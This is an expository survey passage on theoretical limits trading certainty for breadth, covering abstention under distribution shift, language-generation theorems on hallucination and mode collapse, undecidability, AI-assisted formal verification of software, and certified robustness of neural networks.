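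When even the best rule makes a few errors, allowing fewer abstentions raises the bound on wrong answers. In *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift*, Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues (2026) let the user choose η, the largest share of familiar inputs on which the system may abstain. Suppose the best rule errs on 0.1% of both familiar and new inputs. Apart from an allowance for limited data, their bound on wrong answers is then 0.1% + 0.2%/η. Allowing abstentions on 10% of familiar inputs gives a bound of 2.1%, while allowing only 1% raises it to 20.1%.

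In *Iterative Chow Filtering*, Chandrasekaran and colleagues mainly address computing time. Rejectron relies on a subroutine that finds the rule with the fewest errors, which can take impractically long even for simple classes of rules. They avoid the subroutine by assuming that the training inputs follow a known, well-behaved distribution. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) extends PQ learning to sequences of decisions, such as those of a robot imitating a person, and adapts Rejectron to check whole sequences.

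### Accepting or refusing a whole test set

A simpler kind of caution is to judge all the new inputs together. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, study learners that either accept a set of unlabelled test inputs and supply a rule for labelling it, or refuse the whole set. The rule's error rate on an accepted set must be at most ε, except with small probability. So that it cannot refuse every set, the learner must also nearly always accept when the test inputs have the same distribution as the training inputs.

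One of their methods calculates the average of each measurement in the test set, of each product of two measurements, and so on up to products of *k*. It rejects the test set if any average differs noticeably from its value in training. Otherwise it fits a polynomial to the training data and uses that to predict. This works for rules that lie between two polynomials that are close together on the training data. The squared gap between the polynomials is itself a polynomial, so if the averages match, a small gap in training stays small in the test set, and the rule stays close to both polynomials there. However, with 100 measurements and *k* = 4, there are already about 4.6 million averages to compare.

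For some classes of rules, certifying a test set takes far more computation than ordinary learning. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan give the example of rules that output "yes" inside a convex region, one without dents or holes. With *d* measurements, ordinary learning takes roughly 2<sup>√*d*</sup> steps, while any learner that certifies its test set needs roughly 2<sup>*d*</sup>. For *d* = 100, ignoring constants, that is about a thousand steps compared with 10<sup>30</sup>.

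The definition allows a learner to reject a test set because of a harmless shift. Chandrasekaran and colleagues also study a tolerant version, in which the learner must accept whenever the training and test distributions are close. No version detects a change in the correct answers. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan proved that the guaranteed error must grow in proportion to λ, which the learner cannot determine from unlabelled inputs.

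*Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Patel and colleagues, 2026) proves that refusing whole test sets is about as hard computationally as choosing which inputs to decline, when the training distribution can be anything, even though refusing whole sets seems easier. A learner that refuses a test set has told it apart from the training data, and the proof uses repeated refusals to divide the possible inputs into regions. In some regions the learner accepts and supplies a rule. Other regions contain almost only test inputs, so the system abstains there. The remaining regions contain so few test inputs that errors in them hardly matter.

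Their proof also shows that certifying a test set can be hard even for the weighted-sum rules described above. An efficient method that worked for every training distribution would also give an efficient way to learn rules of any length in the form "(fever and cough) or (rash and recent travel)", a long-standing problem that nobody had solved as of May 2026. The difficulty disappears if the learner can choose training-type inputs and ask for their correct labels before it sees the test set.

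### Which guarantees survive which shifts

The table compares a hospital program's guarantees after the mix of patients changes, a new disease appears, or doctors redefine a diagnosis. The entries for the last two methods assume that the true rule is in the hypothesis class until doctors redefine the diagnosis.

| Guarantee | New mix of familiar patients | New disease | Redefined diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
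| PAC bound | Weakens in proportion to the largest weight | Lost | Lost |
| Ben-David bound | Useful if D and λ are small | Can exceed 100% | Useless unless someone can bound λ |
| Weighted conformal prediction | Survives with the right weights, but needs more data | Lost without overlap | Lost |
| PQ learning | Survives with few abstentions if no weight is large | Survives, but may abstain on every new case | Lost |
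| Testable learning | Survives, but may refuse the whole test set | Survives, but may refuse the whole test set | Lost |

Labels from the new setting can fill the gaps in the last column. If doctors check enough randomly chosen cases after the change and find no errors, they can again bound the error rate, whatever kind of shift occurred. This takes doctors' time but doesn't require the system to abstain. Labeling is not always possible, however. Goldwasser and colleagues mention a messaging platform that can train on public messages but, for privacy reasons, may not let anyone label the private ones.

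## Theorems about generating text that is both valid and varied

For a program that writes captions or sonnets, breadth can also mean what share of the correct outputs it produces. Theorists of language generation study this generation breadth together with validity. They call a correct output valid and an incorrect one a hallucination. A system that produces only a small fraction of the correct outputs has mode collapse, a term from earlier research on generative models.

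Validity and variety are each easy to achieve alone, but hard to achieve together when a model learns only from examples. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024) describes a model that never hallucinates because it outputs only the sentence "I am a language model". A program that prints every possible string in turn will eventually print every correct one, along with a lot of nonsense.

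### Generation in the limit

Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, studied this problem as a game between an adversary and a generator. Both know a list of candidate languages, where a language is any infinite set of strings. The adversary secretly picks one as the target and reveals its strings one at a time, in any order, as long as every string eventually appears. After each one, the generator outputs a string and gets no feedback on whether it is right. The generator succeeds if, from some point on, every output is a string in the target that the adversary has not yet revealed.

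This success is called generation in the limit. It is a worst-case guarantee because it must hold for every target and every order of examples. But the generator may make any finite number of errors first, and it gets no signal when it has made the last one.

In an example adapted from Kleinberg and Mullainathan, integers stand in for strings. The candidates are "all integers from 0 up", "all integers from −1 up", "all integers from −2 up" and so on without end, together with "all integers". Positive integers belong to every candidate, so they are always safe. If the adversary has revealed −7, then −6 is also safe, because every candidate that contains −7 contains −6. But −8 is a risk, because the target may be "all integers from −7 up".

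Generating valid numbers is easier than identifying the target. In 1967 Mark Gold studied learners that guess the target after each example and must, from some point on, always be right. No learner can do this in the integer example. The adversary reveals 0, 1, 2 and so on until the learner guesses "from 0 up", which it must eventually do in case that is the target. The adversary then reveals −1 and continues with positive numbers until the learner guesses "from −1 up", then reveals −2, and so on. Over the whole infinite sequence, the adversary reveals every integer, so the target is "all integers", but the learner has made infinitely many wrong guesses.

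Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that a generator can nevertheless succeed for every countable collection, meaning any collection whose languages can be numbered 1, 2, 3, and so on. The languages that computer programs can define form such a collection, because the programs can be numbered.

A generator that uses the first candidate on the list that fits the examples will fail if "all integers" comes first, because no example can rule that candidate out. When the target is "from −7 up", the generator could keep producing invalid numbers such as −8, −9 and −10 forever.

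Their generator looks instead for critical candidates. A candidate is critical if it fits the examples and lies inside every earlier candidate on the list that also fits them. At step *t*, the generator finds the last critical candidate among the first *t* and outputs an unrevealed string from it. The examples eventually rule out every earlier candidate that does not contain the target, so the target becomes critical and stays critical. From then on, any critical candidate further down the list must lie inside the target, so its strings are valid.

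This strategy can lead to mode collapse, because on some lists the critical candidates keep shrinking. The definition of success allows such collapse. *Dense Language Generation Made Simple* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that if the target is the positive integers, a generator can output only new powers of 10 and stay valid forever. A generator of English could likewise add another "very" to the same sentence each time.

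### Full breadth forces hallucination

Kalavasis and colleagues asked for much more, requiring both validity and full breadth. In the original game, the generator outputs one string per round, but later work lets it output a whole set, according to *On Language Generation in the Limit with Bounded Memory* (2026). The set can represent everything a trained language model might write. Full breadth means that the set eventually contains every unrevealed string of the target, and validity means that it contains nothing else.

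In the integer example, no generator can be both valid and varied for every target. The adversary starts by revealing 0, 1, 2 and so on. Because the target might be "from 0 up", the generator must eventually stop including negative numbers. The adversary then reveals −1, waits until the generator's set includes nothing below −1, reveals −2, and continues in this way forever. The target is therefore "all integers", but the generator's set has infinitely often lacked infinitely many of them.

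Removing "all integers" from the list eliminates the trade-off. The generator can then include every integer from the smallest revealed number up, and it has full breadth as soon as the target's smallest number appears.

Kalavasis and colleagues proved that validity and full breadth are incompatible for every collection whose languages no learner can identify in Gold's sense. Gold and Dana Angluin had shown that this includes most collections of interest, even the languages that finite automata, which are very simple machines, can recognise. The theorem covers generators for which a program can always decide whether a given string is a possible output. These include any system that writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, such as a large language model.

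The proof uses a generator with both properties to build a learner that identifies the target. At step *t*, the learner checks which of the first *t* possible strings the generator could output, adds any of them that have been revealed as examples, and picks the first candidate on the list that matches the resulting set. Each wrong candidate listed before the target eventually fails to match on some string, so the learner settles on the target. No learner can do this for these collections, so no such generator exists. Kalavasis and colleagues proved the result both when an adversary chooses the examples and when they are drawn at random from a fixed distribution.

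The result still holds if the generator is allowed to miss any finite number of strings, as long as its set of outputs eventually stops changing. Kalavasis and colleagues also report that later work found collections for which no generator of any kind can achieve both validity and full breadth.

Negative examples remove the obstacle by also showing the learner strings outside the target, labelled as wrong. For example, if the target is "from −7 up", the label "−8 is wrong" immediately rules out "all integers". If every string is eventually labelled, each wrong candidate will contradict some label, so a learner can identify the target in any countable collection and then generate all of it. Kalavasis and colleagues take this as support for correcting language models with human feedback after their main training. However, the theorem assumes that the labels eventually cover every string, while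 human raters see only a tiny share of what a model can write.

### Counting outputs over the whole game

Full breadth is an all-or-nothing requirement. Kleinberg and Wei (2025), in *Language Generation and Identification From Partial Enumeration*, instead put the target's strings in a fixed order, such as order of importance, and measure the share of the first N that the generator ever produces before the adversary reveals them. The lower density is the highest level that this share does not fall noticeably below once N is large. They proved that, for every countable collection, a single generator can be eventually valid and have a lower density of at least 1/2.

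No generator can guarantee that it will claim more than half of the target, even if it knows what the target is. Suppose the target is all integers, in the order 0, 1, −1, 2, −2 and so on. The adversary reveals 0, the generator outputs 1, the adversary reveals −1, and the generator outputs 2. If the adversary always takes the first unclaimed number, each side claims half. At rare intervals, the adversary also reveals a number that the generator has already claimed, so that it eventually reveals every number.

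A generator that takes no risks can claim less than half of the valid outputs. Suppose it always outputs the first unclaimed number that is certain to be valid, so it never goes below the smallest number revealed so far. The adversary can reveal mostly positive numbers and only occasionally the next negative one. The adversary then claims every negative number and almost half of the positive ones, which leaves the generator with about a quarter of the integers.

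Cai and colleagues reach one half with a simple method that temporarily broadens the generator's guess after each contradiction. When −1 contradicts the guess "from 0 up", the generator falls back to "all integers" and keeps that guess for a long time, outputting the first unused numbers, including negative ones. It then narrows its guess to a smaller candidate that fits. The adversary gains a number each time it contradicts a guess, but the waits grow exponentially, so it makes only about log N such gains among the first N numbers. If the target is "from −7 up", the generator outputs some invalid numbers while its guess is "all integers", but only finitely many, because no example contradicts "from −7 up" once the generator has settled on it.

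This theorem is compatible with the impossibility result because the two measure breadth differently. At a given moment the generator may be leaving out infinitely many correct numbers, as long as it outputs enough of them over the whole game.

The figure of one half comes from the race for unclaimed strings, and changing the rules of the race changes it:

- If the generator may output nine strings for each one revealed, it can claim nine-tenths when it knows the target.
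- If the adversary must fix its order of examples in advance, Cai and colleagues show that a generator that makes random choices can reach 1 − 1/e, or about 63%.
- If some fixed share of the outputs, however small, may repeat known strings, the generator can cover essentially the whole target, as Strauss, Butoi and Cotterell (2026) proved in *Generating in the Limit with Infinitely Many Hallucinations*.

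Density also depends on the order chosen for the strings, and users may disagree about which strings matter most. Cai and colleagues proved that one generator can achieve the same density under any finite number of orders at once.

### Gaps in particular regions

A generator can have a high density and still leave large gaps. Suppose it produces every positive integer except those from 2<sup>*k*</sup> to 2<sup>*k*</sup> + *k*, for each *k*. It misses only about 210 of the first million numbers, and its density is 1, yet the gaps grow without limit. If neighbouring numbers stood for texts on related subjects, the generator would leave out whole subjects.

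In *Validity, Sparse Holes, and Breadth in Language Generation*, Kleinberg and Wei (2026) measured the lower Banach density, which is the share of every long stretch of the target language that a generator is guaranteed to produce. For some countable collections of languages, every generator that eventually produces only valid text can be forced to a density of zero.

The outcome depends on how the candidates nest. A candidate is isolated if some finite set of examples fits it but fits no smaller candidate inside it. In the integer example, "from −7 up" is isolated because no smaller candidate contains −7, but "all integers" is not, because any finite set of examples also fits a smaller candidate. Suppose we remove the isolated candidates, check which of the remaining ones are now isolated, and repeat. In the integer example, the first round leaves only "all integers", and the second removes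 it. Kleinberg and Wei proved that if finitely many rounds empty the list, a generator can guarantee one half in every long stretch. The collections that force this guarantee to zero need infinitely many rounds.

One can also place texts in a space with several dimensions, such as subject and formality. Breadth then means producing a good share of the target inside every box that contains many of its strings, including long, thin boxes. In two or more dimensions, the adversary can force this share to zero for some targets even when the target is the only candidate, so uncertainty plays no part in the failure. The adversary can claim strings in a way that prevents the generator from keeping up in all the overlapping boxes.

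Kleinberg and Wei (2026), in *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation*, went on to determine the best possible guarantee for every target in one dimension. It can be any number from 0 to 1/2, and a single generator achieves the best value for all targets at once. In two or more dimensions, targets can compete. In one collection, some valid generator guarantees a share of 1/4 for a special target, and another guarantees 1/2 for each of the other targets. But if a single generator guarantees *x* for the special target and *y* for all the others, then

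*x* + *y* ≤ 1/2

A generator that achieves 1/4 for the special target can therefore guarantee at most 1/4 for the rest, because some outputs can help fill either a horizontal box or a vertical one but not both, and the generator must choose before the examples show which target it faces. Its designer has to decide which targets matter more, trading breadth on some for breadth on others while validity stays fixed.

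A milder requirement is that, when the strings are divided into groups, the outputs represent every group. *Language Generation with Infinite Contamination* (2025) credits this idea, called representative generation, to Peale, Raman and Reingold.

### When errors buy breadth

The theorems above allow only finitely many errors. A weaker requirement lets errors continue forever but limits the hallucination rate, the share of outputs that are invalid. This rate can be zero even with infinitely many errors, if they become rare enough.

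Such errors help when the adversary withholds part of the target. Kleinberg and Wei showed that if the adversary reveals only a subset with density α, the best density an eventually valid generator can guarantee is α/2. Strauss and colleagues let the generator explore less and less often. In the integer example, it could output the next untried negative number at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, with safe positive numbers at all other steps. It would make at most 19 errors in the first million steps, yet eventually try every negative number. If the adversary never reveals more than about a tenth of the target, exploration can raise the share the generator is guaranteed to cover from at most 5% to about 90%.

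Allowing errors also helps when there are deadlines. *A Theory of Time-Sensitive Language Generation* (Ganju, McVoy and colleagues, 2026) counts a string only if the generator produces it by a deadline that depends on the string's place in the order. The adversary can reveal strings from a small candidate language for so long that the deadlines for most other strings pass. A generator that must be eventually valid has to stop guessing outside the small language, in case that language is the target. For some collections, this forces the density of timely outputs to zero under any schedule of deadlines.

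A hallucination rate that shrinks towards zero restores the density to one half, provided the rate doesn't shrink too fast and the deadline for the *i*-th string grows faster than linearly in *i*. For example, if the *i*-th string is due by step *i*², the rate at step *t* has to stay well above 1/√*t*. After a million steps, 1/√*t* is 0.1%, or about 1,000 errors so far.

Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, proved that some collections require a particular rate of error. In a simple case of their construction, strings come in boxes of 20, and the target contains 18 of the strings in each box. The generator may not repeat itself. It can pick an untouched box and output strings from it until none are left. The adversary claims only one string per round, so the generator gets at least ten outputs from the box. At most two of them are wrong, so its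 long-run error rate is at most 20%. The adversary can force that rate by leaving the generator's first two choices in each box out of the target and answering each output with another string from the same box.

Panigrahi and colleagues found such a collection for every rate above zero and up to 100%, which gives a strict hierarchy. At the far end is the collection of all infinite sets of positive integers, for which the generator may never be right. The adversary always reveals a number larger than any that either side has mentioned, so it never reveals one that the generator has guessed.

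More hallucination does not always increase breadth. Suppose the target contains all the powers of two and possibly any other positive integers. A generator that outputs only powers of two never errs, but its density is zero. Guessing other numbers keeps the density at zero, however many errors the generator makes, because the adversary can leave every such guess out of the target. The adversary alternately reveals the smallest number that is not a power of two and that neither side has named, then the next power of two. The target ends up containing at least about a quarter of the other integers, but none that the generator guessed. Panigrahi and colleagues also proved that for any density up to 1/2 and any hallucination rate above zero, some collection has exactly those two values as its limits.

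These collections are all uncountable (too large for any numbered list), so they include languages that no computer program can define. For countable collections, eventual validity is always possible. The hierarchy therefore does not show that a chatbot must hallucinate at some fixed rate.

### Calibrated models and rare facts

In 2024, Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala proved a different kind of limit, which gives a number for a model trained on a finite amount of text. As Kalavasis and colleagues summarise it, under certain assumptions about the facts and the training data,

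hallucination rate ≥ R − M − 1/√*n*

Here *n* is the number of training examples, R is the share of facts that appear exactly once in them, and M measures the model's miscalibration. If a model learns from a million examples, 20% of the facts appear once, and M is 2%, then at least 17.9% of its outputs are hallucinations. This is an average-case claim and involves no adversary.

The number of facts that appear only once in the training data indicates how many facts the data have missed. If a fifth of the facts in a large sample appear only once, roughly a fifth of the facts in fresh text will be new. A calibrated model, meaning one that assigns probabilities to strings that match how often they occur in real text, must therefore give substantial probability to facts it has not seen, such as the birthdays of obscure people. It cannot tell these facts from plausible falsehoods, which are far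 more numerous.

A model can avoid the bound by being miscalibrated. If it states only facts from its training data, M is about as large as R and the bound falls to roughly zero, but the model loses breadth because it never states a new fact. Calibration in Kalai and Vempala's sense is separate from calibration of stated confidence. A chatbot that replies "I don't know" about obscure birthdays uses that sentence far more often than it appears in the training text, so the chatbot is miscalibrated in their sense, but its stated confidence could still match how often it is right.

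### What the game leaves out

In the basic game, the generator may output any valid string, but a chatbot must respond to a prompt. Kleinberg and Mullainathan extended their theorem to the case where the generator must continue a prompt into a valid string. The extension assumes that every candidate contains arbitrarily long continuations of each prompt. In the integer example, a minus sign as the prompt breaks this assumption, because the candidate "from 0 up" has no negative numbers. With that prompt, large positive numbers are no longer a safe reply.

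They also considered prompts guaranteed only to have at least one new valid continuation, and proved a similar result for generators with some extra computing power. Such a guarantee can reveal the answer. For example, if the adversary has revealed −1, −2 and −3 but nothing lower, and the prompt is a minus sign, the guarantee shows that −4 is valid. Chatbot users give no such guarantee, and some of their questions have no correct answer.

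The generator cannot abstain either, since it must output a string in every round. A version of the game that allowed abstention would have to limit it, as PQ learning limits abstention on familiar inputs.

The guarantees also do little to limit errors in any finite period. A generator that errs on its billionth output may still be eventually valid, so no finite test can prove that it isn't. Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that, for a finite list of candidates, a fixed number of examples is enough to avoid all later errors. If the candidates are the even numbers and the odd numbers, one example is enough. When the generator must also continue prompts, there may be no such number even for two candidates, because both may fit every example so far but differ on how to continue the next prompt. For an infinite list of candidates and randomly drawn examples, Kalavasis and colleagues showed that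 the chance of an invalid generator can fall exponentially with the number of examples. The rate depends on the unknown distribution, so an engineer cannot calculate how many examples are enough.

Finally, every string in the game is either in the target or outside it, but a real answer may be mostly right, out of date or a matter of taste. In the basic game, the examples are also always correct. Kalavasis and colleagues do not count a false statement that a model copied from its training data as a hallucination, although it still misleads readers.

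## Limits of proof: undecidability and software verification

A proof can cover every input at once, as it does for the circuit that adds 64-bit numbers. But computer scientists have known since the 1930s that no program can find such a proof for every other program.

### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

The halting problem is to decide whether a given program will finish or run forever on a given input. Alan Turing proved that no procedure gets every case right.

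Suppose a checker could always determine correctly whether a program halts on a given input. A programmer could use it to write a program called Contrary, which takes a program's text as input and checks whether that program halts when run on its own text. Contrary then loops forever if the checker's answer is "halts", and stops if the answer is "runs forever". When Contrary runs on its own text, the checker is wrong whichever answer it gives.

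Henry Gordon Rice extended this result in his 1951 dissertation. Rice's theorem covers every property of what programs do, as long as some programs have the property and others lack it. One such property is "outputs the square of its input". For any program *a* and input *i*, one can write a new program that first runs *a* on *i* and then squares the number the user typed. The new program squares numbers if *a* halts on *i*, and otherwise never outputs anything. A perfect checker for squaring would therefore solve the halting problem.

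Certainty here means a correct answer in every case, and breadth is the range of programs that a verifier accepts. A verifier has three ways to live with the theorem:

- It can err. A tool that declares a program safe after a million random tests always answers, but is sometimes wrong.
- It can abstain. A tool that runs a program for a million steps, then reports "halts" if it has stopped and "don't know" if it hasn't, is never wrong.
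- It can restrict its inputs. If a programming language allows only loops that repeat a number of times fixed in advance, every program in it halts.

Tweag (2026), a software company, notes that fully automatic methods are for this reason limited in the properties they can prove.

More time does not always remove the need to abstain. Suppose a sound proof system, with proofs a computer can check, could prove that each program that runs forever does so. A computer could then solve the halting problem by running a program while searching through all possible proofs, until either the program halted or the search found a proof that it never would. No program can solve the halting problem, so for every sound proof system of this kind, there is a program that runs forever but that the system cannot prove does so.

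Floridi cites both theorems in support of his conjecture. *Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) classes Rice's theorem as a limit of deduction and concludes that such limits "deny 100%-guarantees for security". That is true of a verifier that must handle every possible program. But an engineer usually has one program to verify and can rewrite it until a proof is possible, which neither theorem rules out.

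Real computers have limited memory, which makes the halting problem decidable in principle. A program with *n* bits of memory has at most 2<sup>*n*</sup> possible states, so if it runs for more than 2<sup>*n*</sup> steps, it has repeated a state and will loop forever. With only 300 bits, however, this check could take 10<sup>90</sup> steps.

### Accuracy, trust and human reasoning

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, apply Turing's argument to AI systems that may abstain. They use three definitions:

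- A system is accurate if every answer it gives is correct. If it makes random choices, every answer it has any chance of giving must be correct.
- A group of people trusts the system if each of them assumes that it is accurate.
- A system has human-level reasoning if it has some chance of solving every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

There is a proof that an accurate and trusted system cannot have human-level reasoning. Here, certainty means a guarantee of no false answers even in the worst case, and breadth means the ability to solve every problem whose answer people can prove.

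The simplest version of the proof concerns a system A that always finishes and always gives the same answer to the same question. Let G be a program that runs A on G's own text to find out whether G always stops. G loops forever if A's answer is "yes" and stops otherwise.

1. If A answered "yes", G would loop forever and the answer would be false.
2. A is accurate, so it does not answer "yes".
3. G therefore stops.

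Anyone who trusts A can follow these steps and conclude that G stops, but A can never give that answer.

The full proof also covers systems that answer at random or sometimes never finish. G takes as input a program and a record of A's run on that program. G checks this record instead of running A, because checking a finite record always ends and running A might not. If the record is genuine and ends with A approving the program, G runs the program on the same input and puts "Not" in front of its output. If A ever approved G, someone could give G its own text and the record of that approval. G's output would then have to equal itself with "Not" in front, which is impossible.

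The result holds even when memory and time are limited. For any number of steps T, Panigrahy and Sharan construct a program that does not stop within T steps. People who trust A can prove this in a few lines, but A must reply "don't know" unless it runs for nearly T steps itself. Panigrahy and Sharan also extend the theorem to other properties, much as Rice extended Turing's. For example, a program can be written to do something harmful only if A certifies it as harmless. An accurate A cannot certify it, so the program is harmless.

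The difficulty remains even if A is allowed to be uncertain. In a calibrated variant, A answers "halts" with some probability *p*. Whenever *p* is above zero, it must be within 0.25 of the program's actual chance of halting. This requirement is stricter than ordinary calibration because it applies to each program separately rather than to an average over many answers.

The program built against A runs A many times on the program's own text to estimate whether *p* is above or below one half. It loops forever if the estimate is above one half and stops if it is below.

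| A's probability of answering "halts" | Program's chance of halting | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1/2 | At most 1% | More than 0.49 |
| Exactly 1/2 | At most 10% | At least 0.4 |
| Between 0 and 1/2 | At least 99% | More than 0.49 |

Every gap exceeds 0.25, so *p* must be zero. A therefore never answers "halts" about a program that has at least a 99% chance of halting. Panigrahy and Sharan conclude that A must always abstain on it, but their definition also lets A answer "does not halt" up to about a quarter of the time, which doesn't help a user.

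These theorems do little to limit systems in ordinary use. Each G is built against one particular A, and a different system may be able to answer correctly about it. Engineers could also retrain A to handle G, though Panigrahy and Sharan point out that someone could then build a new G against the retrained version. So every accurate, trusted system has some problem it can't solve, but the theorem doesn't identify a problem that no such system can solve. They acknowledge that the result is worst-case and that a system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems. The theorem allows a system to cover 99.999% of the problems that people actually pose.

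The blind spot may also have little to do with reasoning. Suppose Alice never says anything false, and somebody asks her, "Will you answer 'no' to this question?" Either answer would be false if she gave it, so she has to stay silent. The correct answer is therefore "no", and everyone except Alice can say so. She may understand this too. Similarly, A might work out internally that G stops but be unable to announce it, because the announcement would make it false.

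The theorem assumes that people trust A, which lets them start their proof that G stops from the premise "A is accurate". If they believe this premise only because A has passed many tests, they may be mistaken, and G may run forever. The definition of human-level reasoning also depends on what people assume. If everyone stopped trusting A, they would lose their proof about G, and A might then qualify as human-level without any change to its code.

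Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved. The philosopher John Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose argued that people can see the truth of such statements, so human minds can do what no machine can. A common objection is that people cannot be certain their own reasoning is sound. Panigrahy and Sharan distinguish their narrower theorem from Lucas and Penrose's argument. They compare people only with systems that are accurate and trusted, and do not claim that human reasoning is superior in general.

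### Proofs about real software

For most software, the obstacle to proof has been labour. The best-known example is seL4, a kernel (the central part of an operating system) whose code has been proved to meet its specification. According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), the work took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of code. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) reports that CompCert, a program that translates C code into machine instructions, took about three person-years and 42,000 lines of proof.

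AI has since made proofs much easier to produce. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which the AI model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Smith (2026), in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, reports that the libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for bugs by fuzzing, or running software on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to see whether it crashes.

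A fuzz test covers only the inputs it tries. Anthropic restated the expected results of these tests as claims about every input under 64 MB, and Claude wrote proofs of those claims. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs cover 239 test programs and that the work took a few weeks. Each proof shows that its program exits normally, without a crash, memory error or failed assertion (a check that programmers write into the code). The kernel of Rocq, a proof assistant, checked the proofs.

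The number of possible inputs under 64 MB has more than 150 million digits, so proofs that hold for every input to these programs cover an enormous domain. But the proven property is much weaker than seL4's. A library could decompress every file into the wrong text and still run without crashing. Comparing 20 person-years with a few weeks therefore overstates the gain, though the gain is still very large.

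Proving a stronger property requires a fuller specification. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, says that Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression method, conforms to its published standard. Engineers had already written down in that standard what the code should do.

The proofs also depend on a model of the computer. They describe a program that does one thing at a time, with a fixed amount of memory, on a RISC-V processor running Linux. Most desktop computers and servers use x86 processors, whose instructions are harder to model. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a machine-checked proof about a complete x86 program running under Linux. Like Claude's proofs, it covers the compiled program rather than the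 source code, so it holds even if the compiler has bugs.

None of this conflicts with Rice's theorem, because Claude did not have to succeed on every program. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic is publishing the specifications of some programs for which Claude found no proof. Claude also changed some of the programs. According to OpenNET, it found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including one in the library libexpat that let data overflow its allotted memory.

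A proof gives no protection where its assumptions fail. Symbolic Software (2026) describes a formally verified cryptographic library that produced wrong outputs because of a bug in its intrinsics layer, the code that gives access to special processor instructions. Bhargavan (2026), in *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, responds that developers of verified libraries should state exactly what they have verified, against which specification and under which assumptions.

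### Generating answers and checking them

Any mistakes Claude makes in a proof do no harm if a reliable program checks the proof. Finding a proof may take any amount of ingenuity, but checking one only means confirming that each line follows from earlier lines by a permitted rule, a process that always ends. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that proof writing therefore suits language models well. The checker rejects a hallucinated proof, and the model tries again.

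Suppose a model has a 1% chance of proving a given theorem on each independent attempt. Without a checker, 99% of its proofs would be wrong. With a checker and 300 attempts, the system has a 95% chance of outputting a proof, and any proof it outputs is correct. If all 300 attempts fail, the system abstains. A better model would raise coverage and need fewer attempts.

This method, generate-and-check, works on any problem that people can state formally, as long as a proof exists and the generator can find it. One example from 2026 is Erdős problem 728, which Galois' *You Can’t Patch Your Way Out of This* lists among the long-standing problems that AI systems have helped solve. The question, where *n*! means 1 × 2 × … × *n*, is whether *a*! × *b*! can divide *n*! × (*a* + *b* − *n*)! when *a* + *b* exceeds *n* by roughly a chosen multiple of log *n*, and neither *a* nor *b* is a tiny fraction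 of *n*. AI systems proved that it can in infinitely many cases, and the proof checker Lean accepted the proof.

If the formal statement had only required *a* + *b* to exceed *n* by at least that much, a proof could have set *a* = *n*. Both products would then be *n*! × *b*!, and every number divides itself. Lean would have accepted this worthless answer too, because it checks only whether a proof establishes the statement. People must judge whether the statement is the one they meant.

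That judgement now takes much of the effort. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) write in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs have become easier to produce, the bottleneck has moved to specifications, models and assumptions. In a Lean project described in Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, the team found the definitions and theorem statements harder to write than the proofs, and spent most of its time revising Claude's definitions until human auditors could read them.

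Generate-and-check undermines one of Floridi's illustrations. He contrasted Coq, the proof assistant since renamed Rocq, with AlphaCode, a DeepMind system that writes solutions to programming problems. In his account, Coq offers high certainty within a narrow domain, while AlphaCode is broad but gives no formal guarantee. Anthropic's project combined the two kinds of system. A language model wrote proofs and Rocq checked them, so the results have the certainty that Floridi attributed to Coq.

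The project also suggests that Coq seemed narrow partly because people had to write the proofs. Coq's language can express most of mathematics and precise claims about almost any program. The remaining limit, as with Floridi's verified core, is the need for a formal specification, whereas AlphaCode starts from problems described in ordinary English.

Panigrahy and Sharan's theorem still applies to a generator with a sound checker, because the combined system is accurate in their sense. People who trust the checker can prove that a particular program stops, but the combined system will never prove this.

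### Certified robustness of neural networks

An image classifier has no formal specification, because nobody can define in terms of pixels what a photograph of a dog is. Researchers therefore prove a more limited property, that small changes to an image leave its label the same. This property matters because attackers can often make a network mislabel an image by changing its pixels too slightly for a person to notice.

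Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a network labels correctly and for which a verifier proves that no change up to a given size alters the label. The proof provides certainty because it covers every permitted change to an image, and breadth is the maximum size of those changes. For a new image whose true label is unknown, the proof shows only that the network's label is stable under those changes, not that it is correct.

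A given network's certified accuracy cannot rise as the permitted change to its input grows, because a guarantee for a large region also covers every smaller region inside it. How quickly the accuracy falls has to be measured.

Deciding exactly whether a change can alter the label is NP-hard, so many verifiers use approximations. Interval bound propagation works layer by layer, calculating a range that contains every value each number in the network can take. These ranges can be wider than the true ones. Suppose one layer copies a value *x* to two places and the next subtracts one copy from the other. The result is always 0, but the method treats the copies as independent, so if *x* lies between 0.4 and 0.6, it gives a range from −0.2 to 0.2. After several layers, the ranges may be too wide to prove that the label can't change, even if no attack would succeed.

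Certified training adjusts a network so that these ranges stay narrow. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) also train the network to imitate a "teacher" network that has trained on attacked images. They trained a separate network for each size of change. The table compares the certified accuracy of these networks with that of networks trained on interval bounds alone. MNIST contains handwritten digits, and TinyImageNet contains small photographs in 200 categories.

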